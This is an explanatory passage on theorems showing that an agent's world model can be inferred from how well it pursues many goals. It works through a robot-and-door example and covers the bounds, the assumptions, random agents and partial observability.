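In general, suppose the agent's success rate on every goal of up to *n* steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. If the true probability is *p*, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the observer's estimate is at most

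√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

When *p* is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, this limit is about 0.10 for goals of 50 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,000. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully, and that the transition probabilities don't change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out traps like those that made exploration dangerous for AIXI.

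Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error still fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict. This suggests the method can work with somewhat incompetent agents, at least in small environments.

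Here the observer recovers the true environment, rather than fitting a belief to behaviour. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to attribute a world model and a utility function to an agent that acts completely at random, although such an agent doesn't need to know anything. The competent robot's choices have to match the true probabilities, or it would fail. But the theorem does not show that the robot uses a model to plan.

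### Holding one belief fixed across many goals

To recover the beliefs of an agent that may be wrong, Richens and colleagues change one assumption. They now require the agent's plans to work well according to its own model of the world, whether or not they work in reality. The same method then recovers that model. A robot that wrongly thinks the door opens on 60 per cent of pushes will switch buttons at 12 instead of 6, and the observer will correctly infer this belief.

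This assumes that the robot has a model and acts consistently on it, which is a real restriction. The robot could answer the 20 questions in which *k* runs from 0 to 19 in 2²⁰ (about a million) ways. If it answers perfectly according to a single belief about the door, and we ignore ties, it must press red up to some point and green from then on. Only 21 of the million patterns have this form. If the robot presses green at 6 and red at 8, no single probability explains both choices.

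An observer who could attribute a different belief to the robot for each goal could explain all the patterns, just as Zambrano's observer chose a separate forecast for each day. Fixing the belief prevents this, and the same probability also has to explain the robot's other choices that involve the door, such as whether it goes through or takes a longer route. The observer can ask a program each question from the same starting point, whereas a person would remember the earlier questions. He therefore can't explain an awkward answer by saying that the robot has learned something since the last one.

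The observer learns much less from a few goals. If he asks only about 6 openings and the robot presses green, he can infer that it thinks the door opens less than about 33 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only has to reach the right state on its next step, even perfect behaviour may reveal nothing about the probabilities. They do this by constructing such an agent whose choices would be optimal whatever a given probability was.

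Incompetence causes a different problem. A robot might know exactly how often the door opens but be bad at calculating the chance of six openings in 20 pushes. An observer who assumed that it planned well would then infer false beliefs from its answers. Even a competent agent can be wrong about rare events without failing much. If one push in a thousand jams the door for an hour, the robot may do well at most goals without knowing this.

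### Random choices and simpler goals

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to agents that choose at random. The observer now uses which button the agent is more likely to press. The observer's estimate is less precise, and the agent's success rate on each goal must exceed half of the best possible rate. A robot that chooses a button by tossing a fair coin already achieves at least half of the best rate on these goals, and the observer can learn nothing about the door from its choices.

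Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. We could ask the robot whether it would rather try to open the door on one push or to fail on three pushes in a row. If the door opens on 30 per cent of pushes, the chances are 0.3 and 0.343, so it should choose the three failures. Four failures in a row have a chance of only 0.24, so it should prefer the single opening to those. From these two answers, we can infer that a perfect robot puts the probability between about 0.28 and 0.32. With longer runs of successes and failures, the error shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

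Surprisingly, the theorem also holds when the agent can't fully observe its environment, as with a robot that can't tell one room from another. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals depend on what really happens and have no deadline. The robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door 20 times, perhaps without noticing that it has achieved the goal. It needs to know the probability only to choose the right button at the start. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals concern only what the robot observes, and may fail if the robot has to finish quickly. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about agents with ordinary deadlines and limited senses.

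Even a complete set of these probabilities doesn't determine all of an agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be perfect at every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. For example, a medical AI could know exactly how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and recovery, and an observer could recover all those numbers from its choices. But the observer still wouldn't know whether the AI thinks normal blood pressure helps patients recover, and would need to know this to predict its choice when another drug changes their blood pressure.
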